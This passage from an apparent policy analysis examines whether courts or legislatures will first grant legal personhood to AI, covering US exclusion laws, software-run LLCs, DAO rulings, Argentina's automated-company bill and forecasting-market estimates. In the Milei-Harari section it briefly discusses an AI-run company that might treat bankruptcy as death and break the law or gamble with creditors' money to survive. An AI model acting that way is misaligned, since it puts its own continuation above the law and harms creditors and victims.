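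Representative Michele Reneau, Pody's partner in the Tennessee House, also cited suicides among people who had become attached to chatbots. The link to personhood is weak because, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, a child can form the same attachment to a system whether or not the law calls it a person. Ehrett argues that legal recognition would remove the stigma from relationships with AI, so people would have less human contact and form fewer families. He also worries that it would harden attitudes toward people with disabilities, presumably by tying a person's worth to mental ability. Both effects are possible, but an exclusion law would do little to prevent the first if people keep forming these relationships without legal recognition.

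### Is it too early to decide?

Alexander and Caviola do not want today's language models to be legal persons, but they object to ruling out personhood for every future system. An AI agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court might be able to deter it by taking these away. That could make personhood useful even if the agent felt nothing. They are unsure that this would work, and they accept that AI persons might accumulate wealth and power, or that a company might create huge numbers of voters by copying an AI person. They would address these dangers with narrower laws, such as bans on AI voting, AI marriage or AI access to bank accounts.

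A supporter of exclusion could reply that if AI persons might be dangerous, it is safer to prohibit them now and make exceptions once somebody has shown that a particular kind is harmless. This is reasonable if legislatures would reconsider, but Rost doubts they would, because none of the laws expires or requires a review. He suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it. A law could also require legislators to reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed.

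A legislature can repeal any of these laws, so Rost overstates their effect when he writes that they close the question "permanently". He is more convincing when he argues that their effects could be slow to reverse. He compares them to a 1996 law in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its funding to promote gun control. Research on gun violence stayed legal, but funding for it fell by 96% and took 24 years to recover. As Rost acknowledges, the exclusion laws do not restrict research money, so the comparison shows only that officials can read more into a statute than it contains.

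The declarations of non-sentience are harder to defend than the bans on personhood. A legislature can decide who counts as a person in its own law, but it is a question of fact whether a system feels anything, and experts disagree. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

Such a declaration could also have wider effects than a ban on personhood. Idaho and Utah deny animals personhood but still punish people who torture them. A legislature that came to believe AI systems can suffer could protect them in the same way, without making them persons. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare them non-sentient "for all purposes under state law", which would remove the usual reason for a cruelty law. It would also make it very difficult to hold the kind of hearing Forrest imagines, in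 which a judge listens to evidence about what a system experiences.

### Can a court still be first?

Alexander and Caviola think the main effect of the exclusion laws is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, since AI systems had no rights for the laws to remove. How well the laws do this depends on where a claim arises and what it is about.

If the dispute over a house left to a companion robot arose in Utah, state law would govern the inheritance. Utah's act bars courts, among other bodies, from recognising AI as a person, so the judge would have to rule against the robot. An Idaho judge would almost certainly do the same. Idaho's law does not specify whom it binds, but it is in the part of the code on who can be a party to a lawsuit, and it applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law".

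Tennessee's law leaves courts more room to recognize AI personhood. It defines "person" for the state's code, but judges also make common law, the rules that build up through their decisions. The definition would not strictly apply when a judge develops one of those rules, though she would probably still take it as a clear sign of what the legislature wanted.

State law has much less power over federal questions. Congress decides what "person" means in federal statutes. Its general definition, which Liebman quotes, includes individuals, companies and partnerships but does not mention AI. The US Constitution overrides state law, so if the Supreme Court held that an AI system was a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment, Idaho could not use its statute to deny the system that amendment's protection.

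An exclusion law might still be an obstacle at the start of a federal case. Federal courts generally use the law of the state where they sit to decide whether a party that is neither a human being nor a corporation has the capacity to sue. An AI system's lawyers could therefore more easily argue that it has this capacity in a federal court in California than in one in Utah.

The four laws don't bind judges in the other 46 states. Nichols worried that personhood granted elsewhere could carry over. She told colleagues that an agreement had let an orangutan named Sandra keep her legal status when she moved from Argentina to Florida. Liebman points out that no such agreement exists, and that an Argentine appeal court had already set aside the ruling that Sandra was a person.

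A money judgment would be easier to enforce across state lines than a legal status like that of Sandra the orangutan. The US Constitution requires states to honour one another's final judgments. If a California court ordered a man to pay an AI system $10,000 and he moved to Utah, a Utah judge would have to choose between that duty and the state's ban on recognising AI as a person. The constitutional duty would probably prevail, so a court in one state could make another state enforce an AI system's judgment despite such a ban.

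The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had brought Happy's case, sued to overturn Utah's law in January 2025, arguing that it violated the state constitution, partly by intruding on the work of the courts. A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit that May, ruling that it was not a dispute a court could decide, and left the constitutional argument unresolved. That argument would be difficult to win because legislatures routinely replace judge-made rules.

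Utah's act also purports to bind the legislature, but it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or exempt a particular kind of AI system. The exclusion laws therefore restrain courts much more than legislatures. If any of these four states ever makes an AI system a person under its own law, the legislature will probably have to act first.

For now, though, American judges have shown little wish to do what these laws forbid. Courts in New York and Oregon told animal advocates to take their case to the legislature even though neither state had an exclusion law. Liebman thinks judges should stop deferring to legislatures, because the hearings in Idaho and Utah were full of false examples and misunderstandings. That criticism of the hearings is fair and might persuade a judge in a state without such a law, but a judge in Idaho has to apply the law however poorly legislators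 debated it. These laws would matter more if evidence of AI consciousness improved and judges in other states began to change their minds.

### What the laws leave open

None of the four laws prevents a state from giving AI a narrower legal role, as Tennessee did in 2017 when it allowed software to count as a driver. That rule probably still applies, because Tennessee's 2026 act does not mention driving and courts usually keep a specific rule in force after a more general law is passed.

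The laws also do not directly address AI-run companies. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personhood of such companies. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because only the company is a legal person, not the AI running it, and Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies. Alexander and Caviola observe that the exclusion laws do not specify whether an entity that is not a legal person can run a company.

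A state law that defines "person" to exclude AI could do more to keep AI from managing companies than a law that bans granting AI personhood. If the state's company statute requires a manager to be a "person", that definition would keep software out of the job, but the ban might not. The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would avoid this uncertainty by barring AI from corporate office outright.

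## Companies that software can run

An AI system that cannot own property can still control it through a company, which the law already treats as a person. If the company's rules oblige it to follow a program, that program also controls the company's contracts and lawsuits. The legal status belongs to the company, and none of the four state exclusion laws clearly forbids this arrangement.

### An LLC with no members

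Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already allowed an LLC with no human being in it. A founder forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She transfers money, and perhaps the program, to the company, and then withdraws. The company remains on the state's register, bound by an agreement that nobody is left to change.

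If the program traded electricity, the company could keep selling power and suing customers who did not pay. The program would own nothing, and no human would have a claim on the profits.

The founder's withdrawal is a difficulty because, under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and Bayern pointed out that the 90-day rule is not on the list. On his reading, the founder could remove the rule in the operating agreement before she left. He also described a variant in which she sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and withdraws from both, so that each still has a member.

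Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, replied that courts would not accept this reading. Legislators made LLC law flexible so that owners could run their businesses as they liked, not so that businesses could do without owners. The model act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd for one to remain in force with no members left. Scherer is probably right about what a judge would do. In the DABUS cases, judges faced with a gap in a statute read the rest of it and concluded that it was written for human beings.

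A company run by software also faces practical obstacles. The IRS requires a company applying for a tax number to name a responsible human being, and to report within 60 days if that person changes. Banks have to find out who controls an account.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, objected to these companies for the opposite reason. In 2018 he accepted that software could lawfully control most kinds of company, and he thought criminals would benefit first because the police would have nobody to arrest.

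A company like Bayern's could already exist, since states generally do not ask to see an operating agreement. But it would not meet the criterion for a company shell, because a registrar who accepts an ordinary-looking form has not expressly allowed software to manage the company.

### DAOs in statute and in court

Agencies, legislatures and courts have already had to decide how to classify organisations that run partly on code. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its money and many of its rules in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single computer controls. Token holders usually vote on proposals, and the code carries out the result. Many DAOs started without registering as any kind of legal entity.

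The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, was the first to classify an organization that software can run. In July 2017 it published a report on an investment scheme called The DAO. The SEC concluded that The DAO was an "unincorporated organization", which federal securities law counts as a person, and that it had issued securities. The SEC penalised nobody, and its report did not bind the courts.

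State legislatures then created a form of company for DAOs. Vermont passed a law in 2018 that let an LLC govern itself wholly or partly through a blockchain. Wyoming's 2021 act let a DAO register as an LLC that was either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", with a smart contract as the manager in the second case. An algorithmically managed company still needed at least one member, its code had to be possible to update, and it dissolved if it did nothing for a year. In 2022 the legislature changed the default so that members manage the company, either alone or together with the smart contracts.

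Wyoming's 2024 act created a legal form for DAOs that do not exist to make a profit, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. Such an association can own property and sue in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts. It must have at least 100 members, whereas Bayern's empty LLC has none.

Some DAOs that did not register ended up in court. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, which ran a trading platform, transferred control of the platform to a group of token holders, later called Ooki DAO. One founder told them the change would protect the project from regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, fined the company and its founders and sued the DAO for offering illegal trades. The DAO had no address, so the agency delivered the lawsuit through a help box on the DAO's website. Judge William Orrick of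 the federal court in San Francisco ordered the CFTC to also serve at least one known token holder, and the agency chose the founders.

Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against it, ordered it to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading. He held that it was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, which defines the word to include associations.

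In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and several investment firms that held large numbers of them. One defence was that Lido was only software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because, on the facts alleged, people ran it. He let the case continue on the theory that Lido was a general partnership and three of the firms were partners, which would make them personally liable for its debts. Another federal judge in California had accepted a similar theory about the Ooki project in 2023. Both rulings came at an early stage, and neither was final.

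In the United States, the order was as follows.

| What a DAO counted as | Who was first | When |
|---|---|---|
| A "person" under a federal act, in a report with no binding force | Agency (SEC) | 2017 |
| A registered company that code could govern | Legislature (Vermont) | 2018 |
| A registered company with a smart contract as manager | Legislature (Wyoming) | 2021 |
| A "person" under a federal act, in a final judgment | Court (Ooki DAO) | 2023 |
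| A possible general partnership | Court (Ooki project) | 2023 |

Legislatures were first to give DAOs limited liability, while the SEC and the courts were first to hold DAOs responsible when they had no registered legal form. AI could follow the same pattern. But the SEC and the judges all found a group of people behind the code, and an association or a partnership is by definition a group. An AI system with no members would be neither, so a judge could not use Orrick's reasoning to hold it responsible.

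Wyoming's 2021 act is a better candidate for the first law to create a company shell for AI. It lets a smart contract manage a company, and nothing obvious stops a smart contract from following a language model's decisions. But a smart contract can also be a few lines of code with fixed rules, and the act does not mention AI, so it does not expressly allow an AI system to manage a company. A forecast about AI is therefore still open, although one about "software" would have resolved in 2021.

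### What Argentina's bill would allow

Argentina's bill does mention AI. The government sent it to Congress on 29 May 2026 to replace the 1972 companies law. Most of this large reform concerns ordinary businesses. For example, the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* notes that the bill would abolish general and limited partnerships.

Under article 14 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a company of any type is automated if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. If its systems harm anyone, the company pays from its own assets.

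Article 14 allows a company to have no staff, but it still needs a board. Under articles 10 and 11, a company's founding document must set out who manages and represents it, and the most common types of company must publish those people's names.

The draft also still requires some kind of owner. Stanciuc described human shareholders as optional, which is true in the sense that a company can own a company. Article 24 even lets one single-member company be the only member of another. But article 1 requires one or more persons to contribute to the business, and an AI system is not a person. Anyone who registered as the shareholder on a program's behalf would risk unlimited liability under article 21, because article 20 prohibits front men. Bayern's arrangement, in which two companies own each other, might be harder to rule out, although Argentina's present law voids capital created through reciprocal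 shareholdings.

The bill also introduces a new company form for DAOs, in articles 258 to 265. The company's shares are tokens, and code on a blockchain can carry out its operations. Its administrators must still be human, and the company must register their appointment and removal. Only members the company has identified may buy or transfer tokens. The company dissolves if its main program becomes permanently impossible to run, or if someone changes the program so that it no longer identifies the members.

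A promoter must sign the DAO's founding document. The promoter's unlimited liability has attracted attention, but it covers only obligations from before the company is registered. Once the company is properly registered, it takes over those obligations and creditors can no longer pursue the promoter. The administrators remain liable for fraud, abuse of their powers and breaches of the law or of the company's rules. If the code makes a bad decision without any such wrongdoing, the victim can recover only from the company's assets.

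A victim who finds no assets can also ask a judge to disregard the company's separate personality. Article 3 allows this if someone used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the victim need not prove an intention to deceive. The article requires judges to use this power sparingly.

The draft gives registrars little discretion. Public registries could not issue rules that restrict what the law allows, and a company could appeal any final refusal to a commercial appeal court within thirty days. If the bill passed, the legislature would be first in a strong sense, because officials who disliked automated companies could do little to stop them.

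### The bill in the Senate

The Senate's General Legislation Committee held its first hearing on 24 June. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies inspectorate, told senators that the bill added new technology to company law without changing the rules on civil and criminal liability, according to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister and the bill's main author, said that a country hoping to lead had to bring these technologies into its law. He saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. On whether anyone would use them, he said, "Will this work? We don't know," in Convergencialatina's translation, and added that it was worth trying.

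Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, listed objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The companies bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing party revived the debate despite criticism of Sturzenegger's proposals (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Sturzenegger's bill on private property had just passed the Senate by 37 votes to 33, after the government dropped the two most disputed chapters (MercoPress, *Argentine Senate passes property bill after dropping two key chapters*, 2026). The companies bill might pass in a similar way, with concessions and a narrow majority, if it passes at all.

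Experts disagreed at the August hearings. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, called the reform "the consecration of the trick", according to ANDigital's *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that on 19 August Carlos Molina Sandoval and Diego Duprat praised its tools for settling disputes inside companies, while Eduardo Favier Dubois asked senators to reject the reform and update the existing law instead.

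Some of the firmest opposition was about provincial powers, not AI. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the bill took powers over company registers away from the provinces. The next day Corrientes' provincial senate passed *Resolución Nº 14*, which asked the province's national senators to have those articles revised or removed. Because the provinces have their own senators in Buenos Aires, this dispute could defeat the bill even if everyone accepted automated companies.

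By then the government had made a concession on AI too. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would have to have someone responsible for them. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation, but Bullrich's remarks leave some doubt. She spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also said that the management body should include at least one legal person competent to control the systems, and a company is a legal person. Unless the final text requires a human somewhere in the chain of responsibility, one automated company might be able to supervise another.

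ABC Color still described the plan as a bill on 27 September, in a report in which experts called it an unprecedented leap into the void. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November, so the Senate can vote before March only if President Milei extends the session or calls an extraordinary one. Under Argentine law, a bill lapses if neither chamber passes it in the parliamentary year of its introduction or the next, so this one has until the end of the 2027 parliamentary year to pass one chamber.

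### Milei and Harari

The bill became famous abroad because of an argument between Milei and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, an early success of limited liability. Harari replied that the company had burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the colonial city the Dutch built on the site of Jayakarta. His main objection was that a company without an accountable human leaves nobody to punish.

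Milei answered on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, it matters more that victims have identifiable assets to claim against, which a company provides. He would rather have a claim on a company that cheated him than no protection at all. He added that human managers also look for loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. He also said that the Dutch East India Company could govern territory and wage war only because a state had given it those powers.

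The reply about the Dutch company is good. The point about assets is weaker, because the company might have no money, and without the company the victim could claim against the owner. Milei's comparison with "no protection at all" applies only to the rare system that nobody owns or operates.

Milei also accused Harari of contradicting himself. Harari had said that AI would be reckless because it cannot go to prison, but also that it would treat bankruptcy as death and do anything to avoid it. Milei inferred that AI-run firms would take fewer risks than those run by human executives. But Harari's two claims can both be true, because a manager who dreads bankruptcy and cannot go to prison has a strong reason to break the law when the company is in trouble. If a firm has $1 million left and owes $2 million tomorrow, a gamble that pays $2 million one time in ten is the only thing that can save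 it, and its creditors bear the loss the other nine times.

It is also unclear why a company's bankruptcy would matter to the program running it, since someone could install a copy of the program in a new company the same day.

### A thousand companies with one flaw

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, makes a more careful economic case in the paper whose abstract appeared on Legal Theory Blog. His case concerns only separate assets and limited liability, so it also applies to company shells. He worries, among other things, that an AI-run entity costs almost nothing to create.

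Suppose a business has $10 million and an accident would do $5 million of damage (the numbers are invented). If one company runs the whole business, it can pay in full. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1% saves the owner $50,000 a year on average, so she should be willing to spend up to that much on it. Now suppose she divides the business among 1,000 companies with $10,000 each. The company that causes the accident pays $10,000 and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $4.99 million. The same safety measure now saves her $100 a year on average.

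A minimum capital rule would help less than one might expect. If every company needed $50,000, she could still set up 200 of them, and the victims would still go without 99% of their money. Delaware's draft bill also relies on minimum capital and is open to the same criticism, although the committee that admits companies to the trial could refuse to admit that many.

Zucca also worries that many companies will run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of doing $1 million of damage. If their failures are independent, there will be about ten a year, and a shared fund of $20 million will be enough in more than 99% of years. If a single defect makes them all fail together, the damage can still average $10 million a year, but it comes as $1 billion in one year out of a hundred, and the fund covers 2% of that.

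Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the chance of the shared failure were 0.4% a year, the companies could meet that standard without holding any capital to cover the failure. A fix that halved the risk to 0.2% would prevent an average of $2 million of damage a year but wouldn't lower anyone's capital requirement.

The developer is the one who could make the fix. Suppose the fix costs $1 million a year and the developer must bear 5% of whatever the companies can't pay. Securitisation rules set the same minimum share for lenders whose loans are packaged and sold to investors. Five percent of the $980 million in unpaid damage is $49 million, so halving the risk would save the developer only $98,000 a year, and it would not pay for the fix. If it bore all the unpaid damage, it would save $1.96 million a year and have good reason to pay. Zucca concludes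 that the developer should bear nearly all of the unpaid loss, and that regulators should add up the liability of companies under common control.

His proposals would make AI-run companies safer, but they would also remove part of the reason to form them. Argentina's article 14 puts liability on the company and does not mention the model's developer.

### Competition for registrations

A company can register in one state and do business in another. American courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal affairs, including who may manage it, so if one state let software manage companies, those companies could operate across the country. Governments compete for registrations, which bring in fees, taxes and work for local lawyers. LoPucki expected this competition to make it nearly impossible for any government to stop software from controlling companies,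 because a company that met resistance could move its registration elsewhere.

Argentina is openly competing for companies, and Stanciuc describes AI-run companies as part of a package with a low corporate tax rate and a promise to keep AI unregulated. Delaware, Wyoming, Vermont and the Marshall Islands, which passed its own DAO law in 2022, also hope to attract companies from elsewhere. Tennessee and Utah, two of the states that now deny AI personhood, recognised DAOs in 2022 and 2023 respectively. This suggests that their legislators saw no conflict between welcoming companies that run on code and refusing to treat code as a person.

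So far, though, competing jurisdictions have added humans back as they worked out the details. Wyoming restored companies' members to management within a year, and Argentina's government promised within three months that there would be a responsible person. A rival bill in Argentina's lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs but would require every company to have a responsible human who lives in Argentina. Customers and banks may be part of the reason, since a registration is of little use if no bank will open an account for the company.

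Competition between jurisdictions favours legislatures over courts because legislatures, unlike judges, can advertise a new form of company. It also means a small or ambitious jurisdiction is most likely to go first. But the cheaper company shells become, the less demand there will be for AI personhood.

### A status for the company or for the AI?

Argentina's bill would give a legal status to companies, not to AI. Under article 14, the company pays for damage done by "its" systems, just as it would for damage done by its vans. The AI agent would gain no rights or duties, so the law would not meet the criterion for personhood. Milei blurs this distinction by writing at one point of "legal personality for AI", although his statement is about companies.

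The draft might not create a company shell either, since a shell requires a company with no human manager. It lets automated companies operate without staff but requires DAOs to have human administrators, and Bullrich's amendment would go further in the same direction. A shell would be possible if the final text let another company serve as the responsible person, with no human behind it. Forecasters will need to read that clause before resolving the question, because newspapers will probably report that AI has gained personhood whatever the clause says.

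A program that makes every decision for a company still does not own the company's money. If shareholders replace the program, the company keeps the money and the program has no claim to it. A child, by contrast, keeps her house when a court replaces her guardian, because she owns it. Bayern's LLC comes closest to an exception because no shareholder is left to replace the program. Even there, a developer who had only licensed the program could withdraw it, and the program would have no right to object.

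Delaware's draft is closer to a company shell than Argentina's bill because it would expressly let an AI agent be the manager. If both became law as written, Delaware's legislature would be the first to let AI run a company, even if Argentina's Congress voted earlier.

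## Published forecasts and a worked estimate

Unlike a newspaper, a forecasting site has to decide in writing whether an AI-run company counts as a legal person, because its users' scores depend on the answer. The site's questions therefore record what people expected on a given date and roughly what they thought they were predicting. Predictions without a date, such as Ehrett's "a matter of time", are much less useful, because no event could prove them wrong.

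Most published numerical forecasts come from Metaculus and Manifold. On Metaculus, members enter probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each member once the outcome is known. On Manifold, people bet, mostly with play money, on shares that pay out if an event happens. A share trading at 22% of its full payout implies a 22% chance. The questions on both sites are about whether or when AI will gain some status, not which institution will grant it, so estimating whether courts or legislatures will be first takes some calculation.

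### Forecasts that have resolved

The oldest of these forecasts is Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?*, which opened on 13 January 2017. Its 26 forecasters together put the chance at 25%. Metaculus resolved it as "yes" on 23 February, after Parliament adopted its resolution on robots.

The vote did not lead to a law. The forecasters who expected a "yes" were right about the vote, but the question would have resolved "no" if it had required an enforceable right or duty.

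A year later, Metaculus asked whether a court case would test a program's ability to be the sole partner in an American LLC (*By 2021 will there be a court case testing the ability*, 2018). Shawn Bayern had described companies of this kind, with no human members. A hundred forecasters put the probability at 12%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 5% to 20%. No such case appeared, and the question resolved "no" in January 2021.

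That result is weak evidence about the companies themselves. Somebody could have formed one in 2019 and run it without trouble, and the answer would still have been "no" because nobody sued. Two resolved questions are also far too few to show whether forecasters are good at this subject.

### Prices that disagree

In May 2026, Manifold's page *Will an animal in the US be recognized as a person* listed prices for several related questions about AI. The last column of the table converts each price into a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens if it hasn't already, assuming that chance stays constant.

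| Event | Deadline | Price | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI gets legal personhood in any country | End of 2030 | 22% | 5.3% |
| Any government legally recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights | Before 2029 | 35% | 16% |
| Any country grants legal rights to new "nonhuman" entities, such as AI, robots or aliens | End of 2040 | 54% | 5.3% |
| Any country recognises AI or robots as non-human persons with legal rights | End of 2055 | 58% | 2.9% |

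The first two prices are hard to reconcile, because the second question has the higher price even though its deadline is two years earlier. Its wording may be part of the reason, since a government could announce that an AI is a person deserving some rights without giving it any right that a court would enforce. Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia was close to that. But there would have to be a great many such announcements to justify a rate three times as high.

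The last two prices are also hard to reconcile. If the rate implied by the 2040 question's price continued for another fifteen years, the 2055 question should trade at about 79%. Some of the gap may exist because the 2040 question covers a broader list of entities, though its inclusion of aliens presumably explains little of it.

A better explanation is that very few people trade these questions. Between April and May 2026, Manifold's price for the 2029 question moved by one percentage point, and most of the others did not move. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that, in both theory and practice, markets become more accurate as more people bet. Polymarket and Kalshi, two public prediction markets, now handle billions of dollars in bets each month, while Manifold's questions on AI personhood have attracted only a handful of people each.

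Two Manifold markets on AI property rights give inconsistent probabilities, and too few people trade in them to correct the mistake. *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* stood at 38%, with five traders. *Will some AIs have a right to own property* allows ten more years and also counts state laws, court decisions and agency rules, so its probability should be higher, but it stood at 30% in September 2025, with 25 traders.

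Suppose the second price had not changed by May 2026. A trader could buy "no" on the 2040 question for 62 and "yes" on the 2050 question for 30, a total of 92. The "yes" share would pay 100 if federal law gave AI systems property rights before 2040, and the "no" share would pay 100 if it did not. Either way she would make at least 8 in play money, but she might have to wait more than thirteen years for it.

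The same lack of interest keeps the estimated probabilities of very unlikely events from falling to zero. Manifold's traders gave a 4% chance that a non-human animal will be able to vote somewhere in the United States by 2035. Twelve traders in another Manifold market put the chance that an American court will recognise an animal as a person before 2030 at 27%, even though the highest courts of New York and Colorado have both rejected such claims for elephants. Both numbers look too high, and the 22% for AI personhood may be too high for the same reason.

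Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold have differed even when the question was worded identically. Metaculus' *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse* is about whether this will happen anywhere in the United States before 2035. On Metaculus, 213 forecasters gave it 22% in December 2024, and the forecast had dropped to 15% by October 2025. Manifold's price was 36% in May 2026. The Metaculus figure deserves more weight because it comes from a much larger group, though it is older.

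That question would resolve "yes" if a state merely made it illegal to mistreat an AI system, as states already do for animals. Manifold's *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty*, which runs to 2050, had 21 traders and a price of 73%. Such a law could protect an AI system without letting it own anything or sue anyone, so it would not make the system a legal person. The 15% on Metaculus is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the chance of AI personhood in the United States by 2035, or about 1.8% a year.

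### Forecasts about courts

Only a few markets concern a single institution, and they all concern American courts. Manifold's *When will a US court first rule that an AI is legally a person* had an expected date of 2053 in April 2025 and 2050 in May 2026. It had 15 traders in April 2025, and Accrue, a site that lists Manifold's markets, showed 16 in June 2026.

The rules of that market are looser than the criterion for personhood about which rulings count, since a ruling from any court qualifies even if a higher court later overturns it. But they also require that the AI system receive most of the rights of other legal persons, such as the ability to own property, make contracts and sue. A final judgment that only let an AI system own a bank account would meet the criterion for personhood but might not resolve the market.

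In May 2026, the six traders in Manifold's market *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood?* gave 10% to the 2020s, 45% to the 2030s, 25% to the 2040s and 17% to the 2050s, leaving 3% for later or never. Any case the Court agrees to hear on whether AI systems can be persons or own property would count, even if the AI system lost unanimously.

These prices could fit with the low price for AI property rights if traders expect the Supreme Court to hear a case and rule against the AI. That expectation would match the record of the DABUS and elephant cases, but six people are a small sample to infer it from. The 3% for "later or never" is hard to defend either way, because the Court declined to hear Stephen Thaler's copyright appeal and can keep declining such cases indefinitely.

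In March 2025, the 26 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (2023) had a median of October 2050. They gave a 25% chance to a date before November 2041 and a 22% chance to one after the start of 2070. Natural personhood is the kind that human beings have, and a court could give an AI system the status of a company decades earlier. People who took the Metaculus and Manifold questions literally should therefore have given them different dates, but both forecasts are for 2050.

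### What experts and the public expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. They asked about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median participant gave a 20% chance that somebody would create one by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a larger survey that Caviola also worked on, the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public also gave a 50% chance by 2050.

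For the questions on rights, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to picture the world ten years after its creation. The median answers were:

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median |
|---|---|
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds persistently claim a right to legal protection from harm | 80% |
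| Chance that at least 10,000 persistently claim civil rights, such as self-ownership, legal personhood or a vote | 70% |
| Share of citizens who believe that digital minds exist | 60% |
| Share who think digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share who think they should also have civil rights | 30% |
| Chance that their rights have become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

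The experts expected AI systems to ask for personhood and most people to refuse it. Only one participant in ten thought that most citizens would support civil rights for AI systems. Several pointed out that, historically, protection from harm has usually come before civil rights, which supports the idea that a law against cruelty to AI systems will come before any AI is recognized as a legal person.

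All of these answers depend on a digital mind existing. Combining the 40% chance of one by 2040 with the 37.5% chance of a major political fight gives about 15% for both. The true figure could be higher, since people can fight over the rights of a system that feels nothing. It could also be lower, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They also did not ask when any law would change.

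Public support for AI rights is already close to what these experts predicted for civil rights, and it is falling. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, has asked Americans the same questions since 2021. Support for legal rights for sentient AI fell from 37% that year to 31% in the 2026 results (Gault, 2026, *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*). Over the same period, the share who thought sentient machines would harm people rose from 69% to more than 82%. In 2026, 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans, and 69% supported a global ban on developing it.

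In response to the Metaculus question *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022), 30 forecasters predicted that 15% would support legal rights, less than half the survey's figure. The Sentience Institute compared five such predictions with its results and found that forecasters had also underestimated how many people cared about the welfare of AI systems and how many felt threatened by them. The forecasters may have assumed that most Americans had no strong feelings about the subject.

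How participants are recruited also matters. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the survey to a nationally representative sample and to a sample from Prolific, a popular recruitment website, and the answers differed substantially. This is a reason for caution about *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), which surveyed 1,270 internet users and found that most opposed most rights for AI.

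The 2020 study also tested several ways of changing people's minds, and the most effective was to give examples of non-human entities that already have legal rights. If that holds outside a survey, public resistance could weaken once one country has made an AI system a legal person. Support measured before then would still be a reasonable guide to the first recognition but a poor guide to the second.

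Law professors are a better guide to how courts might reason. Martínez and Winter, in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021), cite a survey of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools, in which just over 6% thought that some AI systems count as persons under the law. In a separate survey of 500 law professors across the English-speaking world, just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing. The two questions went to different people, so the gap is only tentative evidence that a lawyer would do better to ask a judge to let an AI system sue than to declare it a person. A final judgment that let an AI system sue in its own name would still meet the criterion for personhood.

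American opinion probably matters less than these surveys make it seem, because a question about "any country" includes small states that want company registrations and governments that do not have to worry about voters. Public hostility in the United States is a strong reason to doubt that Congress will create AI persons, but a much weaker reason to doubt that another country will.

### Turning a price into a yearly rate

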